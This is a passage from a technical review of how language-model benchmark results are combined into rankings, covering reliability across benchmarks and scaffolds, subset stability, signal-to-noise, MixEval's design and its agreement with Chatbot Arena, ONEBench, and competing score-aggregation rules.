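A larger data set on agents provides rough numbers for the formula. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 task attempts by 54 models (counting one model at two reasoning settings as two) in 13 scaffolds, across nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It split the variation in success into parts. One part is the lasting difference between models, which should carry over to new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. Other parts come from models that suit a particular benchmark, scaffold, or combination of the two.

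They define reliability as the share of the variance in the models' combined scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. For a fixed number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 if all come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they are spread over nine. Adding similar tasks to a single benchmark helps much less. Even an unlimited number would raise its reliability by at most 0.10, and for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks remove the noise from the choice of tasks, but a model's score still depends on how well it suits that benchmark and its scaffold.

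With unlimited tasks, the formula that Hardy and colleagues use reduces to

M / (M + B/b + S/a + C/(ab))

where M is the variance of the lasting differences, B, S and C are the variances due to benchmark, scaffold and combination, b is the number of benchmarks and a the number of scaffolds. Their central estimates are about 0.61 for M, 0.27 for B, 0.13 for S and 0.30 for C. These values give the following reliabilities, if the same scaffolds run all the benchmarks.

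| Benchmarks | One scaffold | Two scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A model that happens to suit the scaffold benefits on every benchmark, so this part of the error is correlated across benchmarks. This shared error sets the limit of 0.82. In the earlier formula, r is S / (B + S + C), or about 0.18. Nine benchmarks with two scaffolds give a more reliable ranking than any number of benchmarks with one scaffold. However, the estimate of S is uncertain, and across its 95% interval, with the other values held fixed, r could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.4.

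Spreading tasks over benchmarks also saves money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues calculate that dividing tasks evenly among the benchmarks would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that using 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. The nine benchmarks are not interchangeable draws from one population, although these projections treat them that way. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, increased the uncertainty more than leaving out any other benchmark.

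To check how well their ranking carried over to new benchmarks, they compared it with rankings from four agent benchmarks outside the set, after removing any related benchmark from the set. Ranking models by their plain average score gave a mean Kendall correlation of 0.46 with the outside rankings. Ranking them by estimated lasting differences, adjusted for the benchmarks and scaffolds each model was tested with, gave 0.79. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was statistically significant on its own. Still, 0.46 is low for an average over as many as nine benchmarks, which is consistent with a leaderboard missing many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

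### How many benchmarks are enough

Several studies measure stability by drawing random subsets of a large suite and comparing their rankings with the full suite's. The most detailed, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), used 57 datasets to compare ten algorithms that learn to control robots and simulated bodies from recorded data. With random subsets of 10 datasets, close to the 12 that a published comparison in this field may use, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 24.7% of the time. This fell to 20.8% with 15 datasets, 15.5% with 20 and about 10% with 25.

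It takes fewer tasks to establish the broad order of models than to identify the best one. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) ranks ten models that classify brain activity measured with near-infrared light. Random sets of 5 of its 22 tasks had a median Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, but the correlation varied widely, with 95% of sets falling between 0.67 and 0.99. A typical set of 5 tasks showed a statistically significant difference for only 2 of the 45 pairs of models. All 22 tasks together showed one for 15 pairs, leaving two thirds unresolved.

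*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for time-series classification and language tasks. Small subsets often preserve the rank correlation, but meeting stricter standards requires larger ones. For time series, adding the datasets most different from those already in the subset worked better than choosing at random.

For language models, *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new model, randomly selected 23 of 44 candidate benchmarks 5,000 times, with a fixed number from each domain. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from all 44, which means that the two rankings order about one pair of models in nine differently. In 90% of the selections, the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.92. A suite of the most popular benchmarks had a lower correlation than the average random selection, at 0.67, because it contained many near-duplicates.

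Even in the final suite of 23 benchmarks, a single benchmark can change which model ranks first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads with an average of 80.90, followed by InfiX-V1 with 80.59 and Ling-3.1-Flash with 80.24. On C3, a Chinese reading test, Ling scored 70.76 while the other seven models scored 97 or more. Without C3, Ling moves from third place to first, with 80.67 against 80.11 for DeepSeek and 79.84 for InfiX-V1. A shortfall of 26 points on one of 23 benchmarks lowers a model's average by more than a point, and less than a point separates the top three. Ling's low score may reflect a problem with the answer format, but averaging did not remove its effect on the ranking.

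All these subset figures somewhat overstate how well a ranking would agree with one from a fresh draw of benchmarks. Each subset is part of the suite it is compared with, so a subset of 23 benchmarks supplies about half the data behind the full 44-benchmark ranking, and agreement must reach 1 when the subset is the whole suite. New benchmarks may also differ in kind from the existing ones. When Omi and colleagues grouped their datasets by how the recordings were made (by human operators or scripted controllers, for example), rankings from different groups had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

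Five to ten varied benchmarks can be enough to separate strong models from weak ones. Identifying the best of several close competitors can take more than 25, and may be impossible with any number if the benchmarks' errors are correlated.

### Choosing better benchmarks

The variance formula assumes that all the benchmarks have the same error. If they don't, adding a benchmark can make the average less accurate. For example, averaging a benchmark with an error of 2 points and an independent one with an error of 8 gives an error of 4.1 points, about twice that of the better benchmark alone.

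In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure this quality with little computation. They tested 465 language models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. They focused on developers who compare small models trained on different data and hope that the data that works best for small models will also work best for a large one.

They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints (saved copies of the model), divided by that model's average score. This definition of noise is narrower than those used elsewhere because it leaves out variation from the choice of test items. To check the measure, they trained 20 more models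 with different random starting points or data orders, and found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between training runs.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores between models (the signal) divided by the variation in a single model's score between checkpoints (the noise). Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, HellaSwag had a signal of 0.180 and a noise of about 0.005, for a ratio of almost 40. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, had a signal of 0.221 and a noise of 0.251, for a ratio of 0.88. A single model's MBPP score therefore moved about as much between checkpoints as the scores of different models differed.

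To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful, they used models trained on 25 datasets, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that the small models ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Guessing gives 50%. Doubling the share and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's correlation. Signal alone and noise alone had little relation to decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it, which accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

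Keeping only the parts of a benchmark with the highest signal-to-noise ratios also helps. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by this ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 subjects had a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full set. For AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, six topics beat the full set by 5 points. Faulty questions may be one reason. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. A subset that works well for one group of models may still work less well for another.

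Larger benchmarks were not reliably better. A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, predicted the order of the larger models better than all of MMLU did. AutoBencher had the most questions of any benchmark in the study, about 33,000, and also the most noise.

Using the mean score of the last five checkpoints instead of the final checkpoint's score also raised the decision accuracy of the 30-task average, from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most single benchmarks the change was under one percentage point, and for a few it was slightly negative. Averaging also helped developers who want to stop a training run early, because the averaged score predicted the final ranking better than the latest checkpoint's score did.

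Changing the metric had a larger effect. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of counting correct answers. This gives partial credit to small models that can't yet solve a problem. The change raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, decision accuracy rose from 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing, to 76.7%.

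### Why an average can predict its own ranking badly

Besides decision accuracy, Heineman and colleagues measured scaling-law error. They fitted a curve to the scores of small models, used it to forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, and recorded the forecast's error. The table gives decision accuracy from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with models scored in bits per byte, and the forecast error for the ordinary score. The results for averages of many tasks look strange at first.

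| Benchmark | Decision accuracy | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 95.6% | 7.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 94.5% | 8.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 65.8% | 0.6 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 68.9% | 1.0 |

Of the 30 single tasks, 25 had higher decision accuracy than the averaged score, but only five had a smaller forecast error.

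Averaging across tasks can reduce the error in a forecast score, because when the curve is too high for some tasks and too low for others, the errors partly cancel. To predict the order of models reliably, though, the errors must be small compared with the gaps between models, and averaging can shrink those gaps too. Suppose data collection X leads Y by 6 points in coding, and Y leads X by 5 points in knowledge. Both leads are easy to detect with small models. But X's average lead is only half a point, so a forecast accurate to within one point can easily get the order wrong.

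Units may also be part of the problem. The reported errors imply that the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 4.4 bits per byte on the reading benchmark DROP, and less than 1.3 on all but one of the other tasks. In a plain average, a task with scores this large can outweigh many others, and DROP's decision accuracy was only about 57%. The average did better when the small models were slightly larger, reaching 83.7% with 150 million parameters, but many single tasks still exceeded 90%.

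Some of the noise in the averages also looks artificial. At 32 billion parameters, the noise in the average of the knowledge tasks was 5.6% of its value, although none of the 18 knowledge tasks listed individually exceeded 2.1%. An average over a fixed set of tasks can't fluctuate more, relative to its size, than its most unstable task. Missing results are a likely cause. If a checkpoint lacks a score on one task, its average covers a different set of tasks and can jump even if the model has hardly changed.

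HumanEval's 95.6% and the 30-task average's 68.9% each measure how well the ranking of small models agrees with the ranking of large models on the same benchmark. They therefore don't show that HumanEval is a better guide to general ability than the average. A test that detected only how much computer code was in the training data might predict its own later ranking almost perfectly. Comparing HumanEval and the average as guides to general ability would require using both small-model rankings to predict the same target, such as the order of the large models on a separate set of tasks.

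## MixEval: a test assembled from the questions of many benchmarks

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) checks its combined score against an outside ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type whatever they like and two anonymous models reply. The visitors' votes determine each model's Elo rating, as wins and losses do for chess players, and a stable rating takes thousands of votes. MixEval, which became the best-known design for mixing benchmarks, tries to reproduce Arena's ranking cheaply by using questions from old benchmarks that resemble what people ask.

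### From web queries to test items

Ni and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for queries, or questions and requests that people had written. The language model Vicuna 33B flagged about 20,000 candidates, GPT-4 labelled which ones were real, and the researchers trained Vicuna on those labels. On their own test sets, the trained model found more than 99% of the queries, and more than 98% of what it flagged was genuine. It extracted about 2 million queries from the archive. GPT-4 Turbo then removed remaining errors and kept only text queries that call for a text answer.

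These queries have no answer key, so Ni and colleagues replaced each one they sampled with a similar question that does. They pooled 18 benchmarks. Twelve are general, including MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA, and six cover mathematics, coding, physics and social situations. To measure similarity, they used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(q) is the embedding of a query and e(b) the embedding of a benchmark item, both scaled to length 1, the item chosen for the query is

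b(q) = argmax e(q) · e(b)

where argmax means the item b in the pool that gives the largest value. The dot product is 1 for identical embeddings and falls as they diverge. The only other condition is a limit on the length of any passage that comes with the item.

The result is a test of 4,000 items, about 95% of them in English. The web queries therefore determine how much each benchmark counts.

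The rule always returns the nearest item, even when nothing in the pool is close. A request for a wedding speech has no real counterpart among questions with fixed answers, so the rule might pair it with a trivia question about weddings. MixEval can therefore match the topics people ask about better than the tasks they want done.

### MixEval-Hard

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both scored above 88% on MixEval, which left little room to separate strong models. Ni and colleagues therefore drew a harder subset of 1,000 items, MixEval-Hard. They gave each item i a difficulty score

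ξᵢ = Σⱼ μⱼAᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is model j's accuracy on the whole test, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if model j got the item wrong and 0 if it got it right. A mistake by a strong model therefore adds more than a mistake by a weak one. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. An item that only the strongest model misses has a difficulty of 0.9, an item that only the weakest misses has 0.5, and an item that all three miss has 2.1.

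The chance of drawing an item is proportional to e^(λξᵢ), where λ sets how strongly the draw favours hard items. With λ at 2, the item with difficulty 0.9 is about 2.2 times as likely to be drawn as the one with difficulty 0.5. Selecting items by difficulty alone could fill the test with mathematics, so the procedure rejects an item if adding it would move the subset's mix of topics too far from that of the full MixEval.

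An item with a wrong answer key also gets a high difficulty score, because capable models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. In one MixEval item, taken from MMLU, the question is how many men Elizabeth Taylor divorced, and the answer key gives seven. Mistral-Medium and Reka Edge answered six, which is correct because one of her seven husbands died while married to her. If 1% of the 4,000 items had wrong keys and the draw picked all 40 of them, they would make up 4% of MixEval-Hard. Ni and colleagues reply that they found very few such errors, and that MixEval-Hard's close agreement with Arena suggests the errors do little harm to the ranking.

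### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Ni and colleagues compared several tests by their Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking and by the cost of evaluating one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They priced Arena's votes at five cents each.

| Test | Correlation with Arena | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 | $0.60 |
| MixEval | 0.93 | $2.30 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.95 | $24.40 |
| WildBench | 0.95 | $88.90 |
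| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | $25.30 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.85 | $0.80 |
| MMLU | 0.83 | $9.40 |
| Chatbot Arena itself | 1.00 | $2,937 |

The paper's advertised cost, 6% of MMLU's, applies only to MixEval-Hard. The full MixEval costs about a quarter as much as MMLU.

The mixtures' main advantage over AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench, which use a language model to judge open-ended answers, is that they cost less. MixEval's correlation is based on 31 models, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 0.97, too wide to distinguish a correlation of 0.93 from one of 0.95. ARC-Challenge, a single benchmark of school science questions, reaches a correlation of 0.85 for less than a dollar, though that correlation is based on only 17 models.

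High correlations are also easier to reach when the models differ greatly. Ni and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o, with an Arena rating of 1287, to MPT-7B-Chat, with 927, and almost any test puts those two in the right order. Among the ten models with the highest Arena ratings, the published scores give a correlation with Arena's ratings of only 0.66 for MixEval and 0.92 for MixEval-Hard. MixEval ranks Gemini 1.5 Pro sixth of these ten and Qwen-Max fourth, while Arena ranks them second and ninth. MixEval-Hard avoids most of these errors at the top, but it ranks Claude 3 Haiku, tenth in Arena's ratings, 19th among all the models that have an Arena rating.

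On MixEval-Hard, the first- and tenth-place models are 12.9 points apart, compared with 5.1 on MixEval. But MixEval-Hard has a quarter as many items and its scores are closer to 50%, so its standard error is nearly three times as large. Relative to the noise, the gaps at the top are therefore about as wide on both tests. MixEval-Hard's better agreement with Arena at the top may come from the kind of questions it contains, or from chance, since only ten models are compared.

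### New items, similar scores

Because the matching is automatic, Ni and colleagues can build a new version of MixEval in under a minute by sampling other queries. They made five versions and ran five models on each. Although 85% of the items differed between versions, the standard deviation of a model's score across them averaged 0.36 points.

The 85% is a share of all the distinct items in two versions combined. If each version has 4,000 items, about 1,040 of them appear in both, or 26% of either version. Only about 0.3% of the queries overlapped, so many different queries must have led to the same items.

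For 4,000 independent items and an average score of about 78%, the standard error is 0.66 points, so the observed standard deviation of 0.36 is lower than sampling error alone would predict for fresh items. Part of the difference comes from the 26% of items that the versions share, which lowers the expected figure to about 0.57. Partial credit on free-form questions reduces the variance further, and a standard deviation from only five versions is imprecise. One would expect this stability from any test of 4,000 items drawn repeatedly from one pool, whether or not the items match web queries. The stability also does not reveal biases common to the whole pool.

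Many models' scores differ by less than this spread of 0.36. Among the 44 chat models in the paper, neighbours in the MixEval ranking are typically 0.4 points apart, and seven models score between 83.3 and 84.4. If two models answer the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.6 points, so even testing them on the same version can't settle the order of most neighbours.

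Comparing models across versions loses the advantage of shared items. According to its leaderboard, MixEval will still list scores from later versions alongside those from June 2024, because scores vary so little between versions. If the errors on two versions are independent, the error in the gap between two models' scores is about 0.36 × √2, or 0.5 points, which exceeds the typical gap between neighbouring models. Refreshing the items works well for tracking a model's approximate level, but ranking close competitors requires running them on the same version.

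### Selection mattered more than breadth

MixEval's agreement with Arena depends heavily on which items it selects, not just on its many sources. Ni and colleagues built two other mixtures from the same pool for comparison. One took an equal number of items from every benchmark. The other gave each benchmark the same share as in MixEval but picked the items at random. Both agreed with Arena much less than MixEval did, and the second was hardly better than the first, so matching the shares achieved almost nothing without also choosing particular items.

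The MixEval paper also compared each large source benchmark's correlation with Arena to that of the items MixEval selected from it.

| Source | Original benchmark | Selected items only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| DROP (reading) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.81 |
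| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| AGIEval (admission and professional exams) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| SIQA (social situations) | −0.17 | 0.60 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.35 | 0.78 |

All ten improved, although a selection has fewer items than its source and can't cover more topics. The roughly 860 items from MMLU alone reach 0.92, and adding the other 3,100 items from 17 benchmarks raises this only to 0.93. The selections from BoolQ and AGIEval reach 0.90 with at most about 210 items each.

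The table probably overstates the benefit of selection, because the two columns differ in more than the choice of items. The original benchmarks' figures come from public leaderboards and cover only 16 to 18 models that also have Arena ratings, often tested with worked examples in the prompt. Ni and colleagues ran the mixture themselves, on more models and without worked examples. The original figures are also imprecise, since with 17 models a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.72. That interval excludes BoolQ's 0.90, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, but a fair comparison would run the complete benchmarks on the same models with the same prompts. The comparison between mixtures is stronger evidence because it was meant to change only the sampling.

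Topic coverage doesn't fully explain why selection helps. Ten of the 13 general benchmarks had a correlation with Arena above 0.5, compared with one of the eight specialised ones. But the full BoolQ benchmark reached only 0.37, even though its questions come from real Google searches and closely resemble web queries. GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, reached 0.78. The two halves of ARC cover similar topics, but the easy half reached 0.58 and the challenging half 0.85. Ni and colleagues conclude that difficulty also matters, and perhaps how densely the items cover a topic.

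These results suggest that adding more benchmarks to a suite may not be enough. An evaluator who adds ten benchmarks without looking at their items could end up with something like the equal mixture, which was broad but agreed poorly with Arena. In BenchHub's experiments with different subject mixes, models' ranks also changed depending on how the items were chosen.

### Arena as a yardstick

Agreement with Arena shows that a test is good only if Arena's own ranking is good. Ni and colleagues report that conversations from the Arena website contain a larger share of technical questions than web queries do, so its voters aren't typical users. They also note that many requests, such as one for a travel plan, have no definite standard for a good answer, so votes on them partly reflect taste. They still defend Arena, arguing that it is one of the community's accepted standards, that a large number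 of votes averages out individual judgement, and that new questions arrive constantly.

They also point out that benchmarks that agree with Arena tend to agree with each other, and interpret this as a sign of a "true" ranking. But a shared bias can also produce this agreement, for example if Arena's voters and multiple-choice tests both favour large models.

Other researchers use Arena with reservations. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) notes Arena's limited transparency and reproducibility, but still uses it as the reference for a new set of private tests, which correlate with it at up to 0.70. Researchers don't always count low agreement against a test. In *LivingArena* (2026), models write questions designed to expose each other's weaknesses, and the resulting ranking has a correlation of only 0.41 with Chatbot Arena. The paper treats this as expected because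 the two reward different behaviour. This is reasonable if a test has a different purpose. But if researchers count high agreement as validation and explain away low agreement, comparing a test with Arena can't reveal that the test is bad. They need to say in advance whether the two should agree.

MixEval was designed to agree with Arena, and a later study tested whether it did so on other models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 23 models with MixEval-Hard and compared the result with Arena's April 2025 rankings. The correlation was 0.73 with Arena's ordinary ranking and 0.82 with its style-controlled ranking, which adjusts for features such as answer length and formatting. The 95% interval around 0.82 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92, so the decline from 0.96 is probably real. Liu and colleagues found that every test of this kind agreed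 with Arena less than its developers had reported, probably because newer models are stronger and harder to tell apart.

MixEval-Hard and Arena sometimes disagree widely. Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.2 on MixEval-Hard and GPT-4o mini only 47.6, but GPT-4o mini ranked 37th on Arena and the Llama model 56th. MixEval's emphasis on factual questions may help large models that have memorised many facts, while Arena voters may care more about how an answer is written.

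Liu and colleagues also averaged each test's ranking with the ranking from IFEval, which uses 541 prompts to check whether models follow precise instructions, such as a word limit. The correlations below use Arena's style-controlled ranking.

| Test | Alone | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | – |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.816 | 0.900 |

Combining IFEval with Arena-Hard gave a better ranking than either did alone. Combining IFEval with MixEval-Hard gave a slightly worse ranking than IFEval alone, even though MixEval-Hard draws on 18 benchmarks. The differences are small for a sample of 23 models, but they are consistent with the fact that averaging in a less accurate measure can increase the error.

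### An old pool and a model that reads the answers

TriviaQA supplies 31.2% of MixEval's items, MMLU 21.4% and DROP 12.4%. Together they make up 65% of the test and 66% of MixEval-Hard. The two coding benchmarks contribute almost nothing, so a model that is unusually weak in trivia loses much more than one that is weak in programming. The shares are meant to follow what people ask on the web, which is a better basis for weighting than dataset size. But web pages are a poor record of what people ask AI models to do, and larger benchmarks also tend to supply more matches because they contain more items.

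Refreshing the test doesn't make its questions new to the models. Every version draws on the same 18 public benchmarks, all from 2023 or earlier, so a developer whose training data includes the whole pool has covered every future version drawn from it. Ni and colleagues keep the web queries private to make updates harder to predict, which protects against training on one particular version. Once the pool itself has leaked, only new sources can help, and they planned to add newer benchmarks. New sources would also help with saturation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89.9% on MixEval in June 2024 and redrawing equally easy questions can't leave more room for improvement.

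*LLMEval-Fair* (2026) also changes the items but draws them from a much larger bank, of 220,000 graduate-level questions. According to LLMEval's site, each model answers 1,000 chosen at random. Two models would then share only four or five questions on average, so training on the questions one model received would give another almost no advantage. The paper reports stable rankings over 30 months and nearly 60 models. However, using different questions for each model makes comparisons less precise. For right-or-wrong items at 80% accuracy, the gap between two models tested on separate sets of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the models share too few items to reduce it.

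MixEval also depends on a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to read the answers. It extracts the chosen letter from a multiple-choice response and compares free-form responses with the key, giving a score from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. Ni and colleagues first tried fixed rules, but these failed to recognise the ways many models phrased their answers, especially on free-form questions. Comparing an answer with a key is easier than judging an essay, and it avoids the kind of formatting penalty that pushed one model below chance on GPQA Diamond. But it still involves judgement. In one example from the instructions, the question is which car appears in the film *Christine*. The key is a 1958 Plymouth Fury, and the answer "Christine", the car's name in the film, gets half a point.

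Changing the reader could change the scores, making old and new results harder to compare. MixEval's software supports open-source readers, so evaluators don't have to rely on a company keeping an old model available. But evaluators who switch readers would have to run the new one on older models' answers to keep the comparison fair.

### ONEBench and the Plackett-Luce method

In *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) went further and removed the fixed test. ONEBench stores individual items with the recorded results of each model. A biochemist can enter "immunology", and the system finds relevant items and ranks models on those alone. The language version draws on HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard and votes from Chatbot Arena.

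Such a collection mixes right-or-wrong answers, numerical scores and human votes, and few models have results on every item. ONEBench handles the mix of result types by ranking the models on each item. If A and B answered correctly and C didn't, A and B rank above C on that item. This discards the size of any difference but puts every kind of result in the same form.

To combine the orders, Ghosh and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each AI model a positive strength γ. The probability that an item puts three models in the order A, B, C is

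γA / (γA + γB + γC) × γB / (γB + γC)

The first factor is the probability that A comes first among all three, and the second is the probability that B then beats C. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, their product is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. A computer searches for the strengths that make all the recorded orders most probable, and the final ranking lists the models from strongest to weakest.

A model with no result on an item doesn't appear in that item's order. Suppose A and C have no items in common, but A beats B on three of every four items and B beats C on two of every three. A's strength is 3 times B's, and B's is twice C's, so A should beat C six times out of seven. The method needs such chains of wins between all the models. If no model in one group shares an item with any model in another, the method can't determine how the groups compare.

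The inference also assumes that one strength value is enough to describe each model. If A beats B at mathematics and B beats C at translation, the calculation may provide little information about how A and C compare in either subject. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge two further flaws. The method can rank A below B even if A wins most of their direct comparisons. It can also rank A above B in each of two collections of items but below B when the collections are combined, although the researchers found that this rarely mattered in practice.

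Ghosh and colleagues compared ONEBench's rankings with those based on leaderboards' average scores. The Kendall correlation was 0.99 for the Open LLM Leaderboard and 0.88 for HELM, but only 0.80 and 0.64 for two suites that test models on images and text. At 0.64, the two rankings disagree on 18% of model pairs. The rankings stayed close to the original ones even after 95% of the results were deleted, which suggests that evaluators could run far fewer tests. The deletions were random, though, whereas real results are often missing because developers choose what to test. The comparison also measures agreement with averaging, the method ONEBench is meant to replace, so it doesn't show which ranking is closer to the truth when the two differ.

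ONEBench adds to MixEval's evidence on selection. Ghosh and colleagues retrieved items for 40 concepts and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the whole collection. To control for chance, they did the same with random sets of equal size.

| Items | Kendall correlation, random items | Kendall correlation, items on one concept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
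| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Random sets of 100 items reverse the order of 11% of model pairs, and sets chosen by concept reverse 16%, so most of the apparent specialisation in a small test is noise. With 1,000 items the figures are 3.5% and 8.5%, so more than half of the reversals come from the topic. A buyer who needs a model for immunology can learn something from an immunology test that the overall ranking doesn't show, but 100 questions are too few to learn it reliably.

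### Mixtures by 2026

The MixEval project promised regular updates, and SourcePulse's *MixEval by JinjieNi* describes monthly ones, but the public leaderboard stopped keeping up with new models. It still uses the June 2024 version, according to a glossary page that the software company Klu published in 2024 and has since updated. The newest model on the leaderboard is OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, which scored 72.0 on MixEval-Hard, so the leaderboard can't help people choose between the models of late 2026. The project also produced MixEval-X, which extends the idea to other kinds of input and output.

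Parts of MixEval's design survive in BenchHub, which lets evaluators choose the mix of subjects, and in LLMEval-Fair, which draws a fresh sample of questions for each model. But Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis keep each benchmark separate and combine the results. One likely reason is that many newer benchmarks consist of long tasks, such as repairing a software project. MixEval's method works for short questions with known answers, which evaluators can mix with questions from other benchmarks. A software repair needs its own files, tools and tests, and may take hours, so evaluators can't simply add it to a list of 4,000 questions.

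## Averages, ranks and win rates: turning many scores into one ranking

An evaluator who keeps benchmarks separate, as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do, needs a rule for turning a table of scores into one ranking of models. Reasonable rules can put different models first even when everyone accepts the scores. This challenges the fourth premise of the argument for pooling, which is that the ranking does not depend on arbitrary weights or rules.

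### Seven rules on one table

The example below uses three invented models and three invented benchmarks. Facts consists of true-or-false statements, so guessing earns 50%. Office contains long computer tasks that models rarely finish, and Maths requires free-form answers.

| Model | Facts | Office | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | 6 | 88 |
| Q | 90 | 12 | 58 |
| R | 86 | 11 | 70 |

These are the common ways to combine such scores:

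- The plain mean is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of benchmarks.
- The mean rescaled for chance first replaces each score s with 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c), where c is the score that guessing earns. Guessing then counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100.
- The mean rescaled for spread first replaces s with (s − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on that benchmark.
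- The geometric mean multiplies a model's n scores together and takes the nth root.
- Average rank is the mean of a model's places on the benchmarks.
- Win rate is the share of comparisons with other models, over all benchmarks, that a model wins.
- Pairwise majority puts one model above another if it scores higher on more of the benchmarks.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 56.7 | 53.3 | 55.7 | P |
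| Mean rescaled for chance | 48.7 | 50.0 | 51.0 | R |
| Mean rescaled for spread | −0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 34.2 | 39.7 | 40.5 | R |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | Q |
| Win rate | 33% | 67% | 50% | Q |
| Opponents beaten by majority | 0 | 2 | 1 | Q |

Each model ranks first under at least one rule, and average rank exactly reverses the order given by the plain mean. The rules can disagree only because each model beats the others on some benchmark or at least avoids coming last. If one model had the highest score on all three benchmarks, all seven rules would rank it first.

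### What each rule assumes

The plain mean gives a point the same weight on every benchmark. P's lead of 18 points in Maths outweighs R's leads of 10 on Facts and 5 on Office, even though R finishes almost twice as many office tasks. Benchmarks with widely spread scores therefore have the most influence, whether or not they matter most. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example with six tasks on which lower scores are better. Scores on one task run from 10 to 15, and scores on the other five never exceed 5. Ranking by total score gives the same order as that one task alone, which is the reverse of the order by average rank.

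Rescaling for chance assumes that only performance above guessing counts. It doubles the value of a point on Facts, so Q's lead over P there grows from 14 points to 28. It does not correct for other differences between benchmarks, such as how hard it is to gain a point.

Rescaling for spread treats one standard deviation as worth the same on every benchmark. This stops Maths from dominating, but it also gives a benchmark on which the models barely differ as much influence as one that separates them clearly. If those small differences are noise, rescaling magnifies them. The result also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Suppose a fourth model scores 50, 5 and 40, coming last on every benchmark. Adding it changes the three standard deviations, and R moves ahead of Q, by 0.61 to 0.58, although neither model's benchmark scores have changed.

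With the geometric mean, doubling a score counts the same at any level. Going from 6% to 12% on Office is worth as much as going from 44% to 88% on Maths, so the method favours models without a very weak result. Changing a benchmark's units, for example by dividing all its scores by ten, leaves the order unchanged. But a single score of zero makes the mean zero, and the method doesn't work with the negative scores that rescaling sometimes produces.

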